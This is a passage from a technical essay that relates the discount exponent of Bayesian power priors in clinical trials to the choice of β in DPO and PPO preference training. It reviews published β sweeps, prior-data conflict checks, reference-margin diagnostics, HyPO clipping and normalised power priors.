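If the two populations are identical, D is zero and a0* is 1, so the old data should count in full. Otherwise a0* shrinks as the old dataset grows. The effective sample size, E = a0* · N0, follows

1/E = 1/N0 + 2D/d,

which means that it can never exceed d/(2D), even with a million old patients.

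In the running example, 30 of 100 old patients and 20 of 40 new ones responded. If the true rates are 0.3 and 0.5, then D = 0.3 · log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.5) = 0.0823, and a0* is about 0.057. The 100 old patients then count as about 6, and the estimated response rate is 0.475, close to the 0.50 from the new trial alone. An old trial of 1,000 patients would also count as about 6. If the true new rate were 0.4, D would drop to 0.022 and the 100 old patients would count as about 19.

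Reznik shows that reducing the weight of all the old patients works better than keeping six at full weight and discarding the rest, even if that may seem simpler. The difference approaches d/2 nats as the old dataset grows. In the example it would be about 0.47 nats, because six patients give a much less precise estimate of the old response rate than a hundred do.

Reznik checked the formula against exact calculations for yes-or-no outcomes. The figures below are for the same two rates and 4,096 new patients.

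| Old patients | Best a0 (exact) | Excess loss at the best a0 | Excess loss at a0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.097 | 3.26 nats | 6.28 nats |
| 200 | 0.026 | 3.22 nats | 17.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.0054 | 3.21 nats | 67.4 nats |

The formula overestimated the best exponent by about 11% in these cases, which hardly affects the loss. With 1,000 old patients, the right discount reduces the loss by 64 nats compared with full borrowing. The reduction is far smaller compared with ignoring the old trial, which would give a loss of about 3.9 nats by the standard large-sample approximation. When the populations differ this much and the new trial is large, a good discount mainly prevents the harm from borrowing too much.

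The loss is also flat near the optimum. Multiplying a0* by a factor c adds (d/2) · (c − 1 − log c) nats, so doubling the exponent adds about 0.15 · d and halving it about 0.10 · d. Reznik concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of D is good enough. That is generous when the error makes the exponent too large. An exponent ten times too large adds 3.35 · d nats, which for a single response rate would double the loss in the table, while one ten times too small adds 0.70 · d. A statistician who is unsure of D should therefore guess high, which means borrowing less.

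Starting with a large exponent and reducing it as new patients arrive doesn't help either. Reznik shows that, for categorical data, the best a0 is nearly the same at every stage. The old data's share of the total already shrinks as new data accumulate, so reducing a0 as well would discount the old data twice. This assumes that the new population doesn't change during the trial. If it does, the trial's earlier patients need discounting too.

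Reznik describes the choice of a0 as a question that had stood open since Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior. That is true only for a formula tied to a stated loss. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, had a guide value of the same shape twenty years earlier. They supposed that the old and new means both come from a common normal distribution with variance τ², and that single old observations have variance σ0². The power prior then gives the same posterior as this two-level model when

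a0 = 1 / (2 · τ² · n0 / σ0² + 1).

For normal data with the same variance in both trials, D averages τ²/σ0², and substituting that into Reznik's formula with d = 1 gives exactly Chen and Ibrahim's formula. Two quite different arguments lead to the same discount, which is some reason to trust it. Both formulas need an estimate of the heterogeneity between trials. An analyst can get one from the spread of several old trials, but a single old trial contains almost no information about how far the next will differ from it. The analyst can instead use the new data to choose the exponent, but that brings other difficulties.

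### Why the formula gives no value for β

A developer can't use Reznik's formula to calculate β for a language model. The formula gives a discount exponent on the reference, and lowering β leaves that exponent at 1. But the formula would fail even for a developer who trained with a true discount exponent.

D would have to measure the distance from the reference's answers to the answers people ideally want, and a developer who knew the distribution of ideal answers would not need preference training. N0 is also unavailable, since a reference model has no equivalent of a patient count.

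The mathematics also assumes that the data determine every parameter, that the old estimate is roughly normally distributed, and that the borrowed sample is large but much smaller than the new one. A preference dataset of 60,000 pairs cannot determine 7 billion weights. Setting d to 7 billion, with D at one nat, gives a cap of 3.5 billion borrowed observations, which is too high to limit anything. The flatness also disappears, because 0.15 · d is then about a billion nats.

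The loss also differs. Log-loss is lowest when a model gives each answer as often as it occurs, but developers choose β by benchmark scores or by whether people like the answers, and they may well want the most popular answer to appear more often than its share of the vote. Reznik expects that even in trials, changing from predictive loss to mean-squared error would alter the constant in the formula.

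The reason for the cap may carry over to language models. In Reznik's analysis, disagreement between the old and new data limits how much to borrow, however large the old dataset is. By analogy, a developer shouldn't raise β just because the reference was trained on more text. A better reason would be that the reference's answers already agree with what people prefer. This is an inference from the trial formula, and nobody has tested it directly on language models.

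### What sweeps of DPO have found

Developers have had to find a starting strength by experiment. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used DPO to train two supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. Each model served as its own reference. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts whose answers GPT-4 had scored, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

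The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The scores below are win rates in percent, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the other.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
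|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Two well-known earlier projects had used β = 0.1, which was too high for either model. But lowering β much below its best value also did harm. At 0.01 the Tulu model scored lower than it had before DPO, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, even at 0.005, so a developer who chose β by that measure would have picked the model with degenerate output.

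Small differences in the table mean little. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, and their own model scored 14.03 at β = 0.1, while the earlier project's Mistral model scored 13.42 at the same β. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did best at 0.02 with 5.89, then scored 4.91 at 0.01 and 5.52 at 0.005 before degenerating at 0.001. The drop at 0.01 and partial recovery at 0.005 look like noise.

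The choice of β can still decide which training method looks better. ORPO, which needs no reference model, had beaten the earlier project's Mistral model and scored 14.7 on this benchmark. DPO at β = 0.01 reversed the order by scoring 16.25.

A newer sweep found nearly the same optimum on a different model and very different tests. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 preference pairs, using seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Plain DPO did best near β = 0.02 and got sharply worse below that, and at 0.002 the model lost almost all of its ability. The paper shows the sweep only as a graph, but its main comparison gives a sense of scale, with an average of 39.86 before preference training and 41.02 after DPO at β = 0.1.

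The results differ with Dutulescu and colleagues' own method, which reduces the penalty on those tokens of a rejected answer that the model also needs to produce good answers. It averaged 41.99 at β = 0.1 and 47.82 at β = 0.002, more than plain DPO reached at any value in the sweep. A cruder control, which multiplied the penalty on every rejected token by 0.489, is more informative because it still averaged 45.73 at β = 0.002 without singling out particular tokens.

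A model can move far from its reference without collapsing. Much of the collapse seems to come from how strongly plain DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, and the optimum near 0.02 depends on that loss as much as on how far the reference should be trusted.

### When a stronger reference helps

The reference can be a different model from the one being trained. Liu and colleagues also tried more capable models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with β from 10 down to 0.005. The table shows the best result for each pairing.

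| Model in training | Reference | Reference's own score | Best β | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | itself | 7.57 | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 1 | 20.25 |
| Mistral | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | itself | 8.50 | 0.02 | 10.46 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 1 | 7.85 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 1 | 11.17 |

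Each model gained only from the reference in its own family (Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2). With the mismatched reference, Tulu 2 ended below its starting score at β = 1 and degenerated at 0.1 and lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be compatible with the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining text. A shared tokeniser isn't necessary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones. Four pairings are too few to show what makes a reference compatible, and Liu and colleagues say the field lacks good tools for measuring compatibility.

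With a compatible reference, the best β was 1, which is 50 to 100 times the best value when the model was its own reference. This fits the trial formula, which implies that an analyst should borrow more from a source that disagrees less with the new evidence. A more mundane explanation is that at a high β, DPO mostly trains the model to reproduce the reference's margins between answers, so a weak model learns by copying a strong one. The Mistral model scored 20.25, still slightly below the 20.55 of the reference it was copying. The two are the same size, so a developer who had that reference could simply have used it.

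Liu and colleagues also used their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference for a new round of training from the original checkpoint. The best β was again 1. It gave a score of 16.75, half a point above the reference model's, which is too small a difference to mean much.

### The reward matters as much as the reference

With PPO, the best β depends on how good the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model against two reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. In pilot runs they tried β values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. They settled on 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

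With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped a great deal as β shrank. Training with the larger one held up better at low values and reached a higher overall score at a lower β. Ivison and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. Some of the difference might come from the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum and they didn't rescale the rewards. But they report that their runs were quite robust to differences in reward range, which makes this less likely.

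The best β also depended on the test. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β shown, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so optimising harder against the reward was bound to raise scores there. A developer who tuned β on that benchmark alone would set it too low for a general-purpose model.

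When a program can check the answers, training may work best with no anchor. *AGPO* (2026) compares β at 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Zero gave the best single-attempt accuracy on all five benchmarks, though the margins were small (on MATH, for example, 77.2% against 76.3% at 0.001). However, performance declined noticeably when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps.

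Training on fresh data may also lower the best β. In online DPO, the model keeps generating new answers during training and a judge labels them, so the pairs stay close to what the model currently produces. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an online DPO sweep from β = 0.1 to 0.002, with 40,000 training prompts. Quality on a separate "gold" rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points as β fell. The best result came at 0.002, the same value at which offline DPO on OLMo 3 had collapsed. Since this was the smallest value tried, the best β could be lower still.

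Online training doesn't always work best with such a weak anchor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three values and finds that, after three rounds, the middle one, 0.03, gives the best results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

### Why the measured optimum is narrower

In Reznik's formula, halving the best a0 for a single response rate adds 0.10 nats to a loss of about 3.2. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 took Tulu 2 from its best score to below its starting point, and halving it again broke the model. Nats and win rates are different units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Borrowing too much is the more harmful error when setting a0, whereas in plain DPO it is more harmful to anchor too weakly, and a β several times too large still gives much of the benefit.

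Part of the reason is that lowering a0 only removes old data, while lowering β also sharpens the learned preferences, including the mistaken ones. Liu and colleagues found that as β fell, the probabilities of a small set of tokens moved very far from their values under the reference. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, which made answers longer. A penalty on whole answers did little to stop these shifts.

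The way developers run sweeps may also make the optimum look narrower or move it. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β affects the speed of training as well as its target. Let Δ be how far the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, relative to the reference. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size

β · σ(−β · Δ).

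At the start of training, Δ is zero and the slope is β/2, so dividing β by ten also makes the first update ten times smaller, unless the optimiser compensates.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale its updates to compensate. The model ended 0.54 nats per token from its reference at β = 0.01 and 0.83 away at 0.002. At the smallest value, 0.0005, it barely moved, even though the anchor was nominally weakest there. AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales its updates and hides much of the effect until β is very small. Dutulescu and colleagues used a version of AdamW, so the collapse they saw at 0.002 seems to have happened because the model moved too far. But they ran the whole sweep at a learning rate five times the one they chose for plain DPO in their main comparison. At the lower rate, DPO might not have collapsed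 until β was smaller.

Kruzhilov also shows why DPO losses can't be compared across values of β. The loss depends only on the product β · Δ, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves the loss unchanged. In one such pair of runs, with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 and learning rates set to match, the validation losses were nearly identical, but the models' KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points.

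Random variation between runs is the remaining problem. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tried 13 values of β on three 7-billion-parameter models, treating a larger β as weaker anchoring to the reference, the reverse of the usual reading. In the main Mistral run, the score on logic questions was positive at 0.008, negative at 0.009 and positive again at 0.010, and near these values a different random seed could flip the sign. A Qwen model changed smoothly over the same range. The logic score is based on three questions and each run lasted only 200 steps, so these sign changes may be mostly noise. If seeds matter this much, one run per value cannot locate a narrow optimum.

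### Choosing the first grid

The measured optima vary too much to support a universal default, but they suggest where to start. The starting values below are a judgement based on the sweeps above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Type of training | First values of β to try | Where the best value fell |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, model is its own reference | 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 (Liu and colleagues; Dutulescu and colleagues) |
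| DPO, stronger reference from the same family | 10, 1, 0.1 | 1 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Online preference training | 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 | 0.03 in one sweep, 0.002 or lower in another |
| PPO with a learned reward | 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.05 or 0.0325, depending on the reward model (Ivison and colleagues) |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.001, 0 | 0 (*AGPO*) |

The useful range covers several powers of ten, so most neighbouring values differ by a factor of two or more. Equal steps would waste most of the runs on values near the top of the range. A developer can then proceed as follows.

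1. Fix the reference, the data, the number of steps and the scale of the rewards. Check in the code that a larger β really does hold the model closer.
2. Start with the largest β and work down, beginning every run from the same checkpoint. Stop at the first value that produces degenerate text, since lower ones will probably waste computing time.
3. For each run, record the KL divergence from the reference and the scores on several unrelated tests. At least one test should measure an ability that preference training could damage, such as mathematics. Ignore differences in DPO loss between values of β, and don't pick the winner by ranking accuracy.
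4. If the best value is at either end of the grid, extend the grid in that direction. The online DPO sweep above would have needed this step.
5. Repeat the best value and the one below it at a second learning rate. If the winner changes, the sweep was partly measuring the speed of training.
6. Run the best value and its neighbours again with at least two more random seeds.
7. If two values are still too close to separate, take the larger. In the DPO sweeps, a β somewhat too high cost a few points, and one somewhat too low could ruin the model.

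Limited compute may force some shortcuts. One DPO run took Dutulescu and colleagues about 40 GPU-hours, so testing four values of β with three seeds each would take about 480. A PPO run with the smaller reward model took Ivison and colleagues three days on a pod of 256 specialised chips. For runs that large, a developer may only have enough compute to try three values. The repeat runs should go to the lowest β still in contention, where a lucky seed would do the most harm.

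## Testing whether new preferences contradict the reference

A sweep over β finds the value that scores best, but it doesn't show whether the reference and the new preferences disagree, or on which prompts. Trial statisticians call such disagreement prior-data conflict and have a standard test for it. The idea behind the test also applies to preference data, but its p-value does not.

### The prior predictive check

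*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (Box, 1980) divides a Bayesian model into a posterior part, for estimation, and a predictive part, for criticising the model. The predictive part is the distribution of datasets expected under the prior and the likelihood. If the real data fall far into its tail, something in the model is probably wrong.

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) narrows this check to test the prior specifically. A Bayesian model can fail because its sampling model is wrong, which makes the data surprising whatever the true response rate is, or because its prior favours rates that the data make implausible. To isolate the second failure, Evans and Moshonov compare only the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the shortest summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. For a response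 rate, this is the number of responders. They prove that any further detail in the data has the same distribution under every prior.

In the running example, 30 of 100 old patients and 20 of 40 new ones responded. The old trial predicts a rate of 0.30, with a variance of 0.21/(100 · a0). If the true rate were 0.30, chance among the 40 new patients would add a variance of 0.21/40. The standardised gap is therefore

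z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.21/(100 · a0) + 0.21/40).

At full borrowing, z is about 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.02, so a gap this large would occur in roughly one trial in 50 if the old data were a fair guide. An exact calculation on the counts gives a p-value of 0.026. Penn's (2026) *bayprior*, a software package for checking priors, takes the second variance from the new data instead, which gives 0.029.

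### Why discounting and small samples hide a conflict

| a0 | z | p-value | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.389 |
| 0.4 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The two trials are the same in every row. Discounting makes the prior wider, and a wide enough prior is compatible with almost any result. Evans and Moshonov show that in the extreme case of a uniform prior on a response rate, the p-value is exactly 1 whatever the data are. At a0 = 0.4, the example just passes the check at the usual 5% threshold, but the old trial still pulls the estimate ten percentage points below the new patients' rate.

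*On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior to avoid conflict, because doing so biases the analysis. A heavy discount may still be right for other reasons (Reznik's formula gave an a0 of about 0.057 for these two rates), but getting a high p-value doesn't justify it. An analyst who wants to know whether the trials disagree should run the check at a0 = 1. Running it again at the chosen exponent only tests whether the discounted prior still conflicts with the new data.

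Conflict is also harder to detect in small trials. With 5 responders among 10 new patients, the observed rate is again 0.50, but the p-value at full borrowing is 0.19. With 200 responders among 400, the p-value is about 0.0001. If the true new rate is 0.50, the check at the 5% level detects the conflict in about 68% of trials with 40 patients and 38% of trials with 10. Penn notes that such checks typically lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no decision, and recommends reporting a continuous measure of surprise alongside the p-value.

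Once the old data have been discounted, adding more patients doesn't always solve the problem. Evans and Moshonov show that, as a trial grows, the p-value settles at a level that depends on how many prior standard deviations separate the true value from the prior's centre. At a0 = 0.1 and a true rate of 0.50, that level is about 0.17, so no number of new patients would reliably reveal the conflict.

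A real conflict can also be harmless. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the conclusion with the one a noninformative prior would give, and ignoring the conflict if the difference doesn't matter in practice. If 2,000 of 4,000 new patients had responded, the conflict would be much more obvious than in the trial of 40, but full borrowing would lower the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.495. Developers can't count on more data to make a conflict harmless in this way, because at a fixed β more preference labels do not reduce the reference's influence.

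### Measuring conflict with reference margins

A predictive check needs a statistic and a distribution to compare it with. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) explains that the distribution can be simulated when the likelihood is too hard to calculate. For preference data, the natural statistic is the reference margin, which is negative when the reference assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. A developer can compute it for every pair before training by running the frozen reference once over each answer.

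The labels the reference predicts are harder to specify. The simplest assumption is that people choose between two answers in proportion to each answer's probability under the reference. The probability of the annotator's choice is then σ(margin), or about 5% for a margin of −3. But margins add up over every token. If two 300-token answers differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token and the annotator chose the less likely one, the margin is −30 nats, and that choice had a probability of about one in ten trillion. A single pair like that would reject any reference, so a literal p-value is useless for whole answers.

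The share of pairs with negative margins is more informative. A share well below 50% means that the reference mostly agrees with the labels. If the share is near 50%, the reference's margins barely predict what people prefer, but they don't contradict it either. If the reference does contradict people's preferences, the share should be well above 50%, at least for some kinds of prompt.

The share of negative margins can differ widely between topics without this showing in the overall share. For example, if 30% of margins are negative on coding prompts and 70% on medical prompts, the overall share is 50% when there are equal numbers of each. Developers should therefore calculate the share separately for each topic. With 400 pairs in a topic, chance alone can move its share by about five percentage points either way.

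A second breakdown is by label confidence, measured by how many annotators agreed or by the gap between the two answers' scores. If wrong labels cause many of the negative margins, the share of negative margins should fall as confidence rises. If that share stays high among unanimous labels, random labelling mistakes are a poor explanation. These breakdowns adapt the trial check by analogy, and nobody has tested them as a guide to choosing β.

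In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the overall share of negative margins among the roughly 61,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback training set. They compared three Llama-3-8B references: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a version trained further with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The stronger references had fewer negative margins, but the share was still about 45% for the SimPO model.

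With so many pairs, 45% is about 25 standard errors below 50%, so the agreement is not due to chance. But it is slight, and random guessing would pick the preferred answer nearly as often. The two references in Liu and colleagues' DPO sweep did worse than random guessing, ranking about 56% of held-out pairs the wrong way before training.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues argue that negative margins make DPO stop too early. Write m_ref for the reference margin and m_θ for the same quantity under the model in training. In these terms, DPO's weight on each pair's gradient is

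σ(−β · (m_θ − m_ref)),

so the training signal depends on how far the model has improved on the reference, whether or not it ranks the pair correctly.

In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3, and training has raised the model's margin to −1. The model still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one. But its margin is now 2 nats above the reference's, so the weight has dropped to σ(−2), or 0.119. With a neutral reference, whose margin is zero, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.731. Yuan and colleagues call this loss of signal "premature satisfaction".

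Their remedy, HyPO, replaces m_ref with max(0, m_ref), so negative reference margins become zero and positive ones stay the same. This takes a one-line change to the DPO code and adds almost no computing time.

Premature satisfaction is not a mistake under the KL-penalised objective. Suppose 88% of judges prefer the first answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 1, the optimal margin is the reference margin of −3 plus 2, or −1, which is the margin this example has already reached. The argument for clipping therefore has to be that we shouldn't trust the reference this much on pairs it ranks wrongly.

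Clipping can also be compared with a power prior. Slocum and colleagues' variant of DPO gives the reference margin its own coefficient. HyPO in effect sets that coefficient to zero for pairs where the reference disagrees with the label and leaves it at β for all others, so the reference counts either fully or not at all for each pair.

Clipping has an odd effect when judges are evenly split. Suppose the reference favours answer A over answer B by a margin m. The reference margin stays at m for the half of the labels that pick A, but it is −m for the half that pick B, and HyPO clips that to zero. Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero gives a final margin of m/2 at any β, where DPO would have kept m. Clipping therefore acts like a discount exponent of one half in this case. This result follows from the loss alone, and no experiment supports it.

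The effect of clipping also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 1 in their worked example but 0.01 in their controlled experiment. At 0.01, margins of −3 and −1 give a weight of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 with clipping, so clipping makes almost no difference. To reproduce the example's weights at this β, the margins would have to be −300 and −100. Long answers can have margins that large, particularly when one is much longer than the other. So at a small β, clipping probably has most of its effect on the pairs where length distorts the margin most.

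### How much clipping adds

In the controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, changing only the clipping rule. Both runs used the same supervised fine-tuned checkpoint as starting point and reference. The DPO model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and the HyPO model ranked 60.4% correctly. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the judge preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time.

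The full method also uses a better reference, a SimPO-trained model of the same architecture. It then adds a "home advantage" of 10 nats, a constant that the preferred answer has to overcome before the training signal fades. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent, with these components separated.

| Training method | Corrected for length | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
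| DPO plus a loss for imitating preferred answers | 26.1 | 21.9 |
| Clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Clipping and home advantage | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| Clipping and better reference | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| Full HyPO | 34.7 | 33.6 |

The paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is for the full HyPO method. Averaged over the raw and corrected scores of two Llama models, full HyPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, and clipping alone beat it by 4.7, about half as much.

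The ablation doesn't include a run of DPO with the better reference but without clipping, so it doesn't show how much clipping helps once a developer has a better reference.

Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, full HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-corrected win rate was only 3.8 points higher. HyPO may also be worse than DPO for mathematics. It scored lower on grade-school problems in three of the four main settings, with the largest drop from 54.7% to 49.7%. But its average over six tests of general ability was higher than DPO's in three settings.

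### What else can make a margin negative

HyPO treats disagreement between the reference and a preference label as an error in the reference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes labels are generally reliable. When the label is wrong and the reference is right, they say, HyPO pushes the model hard towards the label and may amplify the noise more than DPO would.

Wrong labels can't explain all of the 45% of pairs with negative margins. If the reference ranked every pair correctly, 45% of the labels would have to be wrong, which would mean that annotators were nearly guessing. If instead 20% of labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the reference's mistakes, the reference must rank about 42% of pairs wrongly to produce the observed figure. About 26% of the pairs with negative margins would then have wrong labels, compared with 15% of the others, so clipping would strengthen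 the push towards the worse answer in about a quarter of the pairs it affects.

Length is a more likely explanation. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. If the average drop is one nat per token, a 300-token answer scores 100 nats lower than a 200-token one, whatever their quality. Yuan and colleagues did not adjust their margins for length. Their strongest reference was trained with SimPO, which uses log-probability per token, so it could rank a pair correctly by that measure and still have a negative total margin. Since GPT-4's scores favour long answers, this pattern is probably common in UltraFeedback.

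Per-token margins are therefore a better guide to whether people's preferences contradict the reference. Developers should report total margins as well, because DPO uses totals and they are the right measure for predicting its training signal.

Sampling noise is another possibility. Each answer in the dataset is only one of many ways a model could have expressed the same content, and an unusual phrase can lower an answer's log-probability by several nats without making the answer worse. If two answers are close in probability, the sign of the margin may depend mostly on word choice.

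| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | New annotators judge a sample without seeing the old labels | They reverse more labels among negative-margin pairs |
| Length | Recompute margins per token, and on pairs of similar length | The share of negative margins falls sharply |
| Sampling noise | Reword both answers several times and recompute | The sign changes from one wording to another |
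| Real conflict | Recompute the share on pairs that pass the other tests | The share stays well above 50%, perhaps only in some topics |

### Relabelling a sample

Relabelling should come first. Evans and Moshonov say that looking for prior-data conflict makes no sense once the sampling model has failed, and unreliable labels are the closest equivalent to that failure in preference training. The procedure below is a proposal based on that ordering.

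1. Draw 200 pairs with negative reference margins and 200 with positive ones, spread across the main topics. Shuffle them together so that annotators can't tell the groups apart.
2. Have at least three new annotators judge each pair under the original instructions, with the answers in random order. Recruit them from the same population as before, since a different group may simply have different preferences.
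3. Set aside pairs on which the new annotators are closely divided. Neither answer is clearly better, so neither label is really wrong.
4. For the rest, compare how often the new majority reverses the old label in each group. If the rates were 26% and 15%, as in the calculation above, samples of this size would show a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.
5. Recompute the share of negative margins with the corrected labels, both in total and per token, and look at each topic separately.

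If label reversals are concentrated among pairs with negative margins, that would be evidence against clipping, because the reference would have correctly ranked some pairs that the annotators got wrong. If the labels are confirmed and the reference still ranks most pairs in a topic wrongly, the new preferences do contradict the reference on that topic. A single β for the whole dataset is then a poor compromise, because it anchors the model as firmly there as on topics where the reference is right.

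All of these tests use the reference as it was before training. Wrong rankings by the trained model are weaker evidence of a contradiction, because DPO can produce them even with a neutral reference and perfect data. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this with a model that has one adjustable weight and three possible answers, worth 1, 2 and 0 points. Raising the weight makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable.

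The reference in their example gives all three answers equal probability, so every reference margin is zero. The labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but nearly all compare the first answer with the third. To fit those labels, DPO raises the weight, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. With a large enough β, the trained model ranks the top two answers in the wrong order and earns a lower average reward than the reference. This happens because the model is too inflexible to fit all the preferences at once and the data is lopsided, so neither relabelling nor a better-informed choice of β would fix it.

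## How trial statisticians let the data set the discount

A test for conflict shows whether old and new data disagree, but the analyst still has to turn the result into an exponent. Adaptive methods set that exponent, a0, according to how well the old data match the new. The best-known of these methods discounts old data that conflict with the new trial, but it provably never gives them full weight, even when the two trials agree perfectly.

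### Why the exponent needs a normalising constant

The obvious approach is to treat a0 as one more unknown, give it a prior of its own and let Bayes' theorem update it. Ibrahim and Chen's original version multiplied three terms:

L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ) · p(a0).

Ye and colleagues explain what goes wrong. Integrating this expression over θ leaves p(a0) multiplied by

C(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ) dθ,

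which varies with a0, so the old data change the distribution of a0 before the new trial has a single patient. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant also changes the answer, although such constants normally have no effect in Bayesian statistics.

The effect can be enormous. In the running example, 30 of 100 old patients and 20 of 40 new ones responded. Suppose θ and a0 both start with flat priors. A statistician can write the old likelihood for the number of responders or for the exact sequence of successes and failures, and both versions contain the same information about the response rate. With the count, the density of a0 at 1 is 1/101 of its density at 0. With the sequence, the ratio is about 3 × 10^−28, and 99.9% of the probability for a0 lies below 0.1. An analyst who happened to use the sequence would discard nearly all of the old trial before comparing it with the new one.

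Duan, Ye and Smith proposed the repair in 2006, in a paper on water quality. They divided by C(a0):

p(θ, a0 | D0) = [L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ) / C(a0)] · p(a0).

This is the normalised power prior. For every a0 with a finite C(a0), the part in brackets is a proper distribution over θ. The old data alone therefore leave p(a0) unchanged, and any constant in the likelihood cancels. Once the new data D arrive,

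p(a0 | D, D0) ∝ p(a0) · m(a0), where m(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D) · L(θ | D0)^a0 · p0(θ) dθ / C(a0).

The marginal likelihood m(a0) is the probability of the new data as predicted from the discounted old data. An exponent gains weight if using it would have predicted the new trial well.

The repair requires extra computation. C(a0) has a simple formula for a response rate, but must be estimated numerically for most regression models. Ye and colleagues use the fact that the slope of log C(a0) equals the average log-likelihood of the old data under the power prior with that exponent. Software can estimate the slope at a grid of exponents, integrate the slopes numerically to approximate log C(a0), and interpolate between grid points.

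### Why agreement barely moves the exponent

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, tried the method on two trials comparing the drugs fidaxomicin and vancomycin for diarrhoea caused by *C. difficile*. The older trial had 629 patients and a risk ratio of 1.17, and the newer one had 535 patients and a risk ratio of 1.16. Real trials rarely agree more closely, yet the posterior for a0 hardly differed from its flat prior.

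The algebra shows why. Let g be the gap between the two estimates, and σ and σ0 their standard errors in the new and old trials. For normally distributed estimates and a flat initial prior, m(a0) is the density of a gap of size g under a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² + σ0²/a0. If the estimates agree exactly, g is zero and

m(1) / m(a0) = √[(σ² + σ0²/a0) / (σ² + σ0²)],

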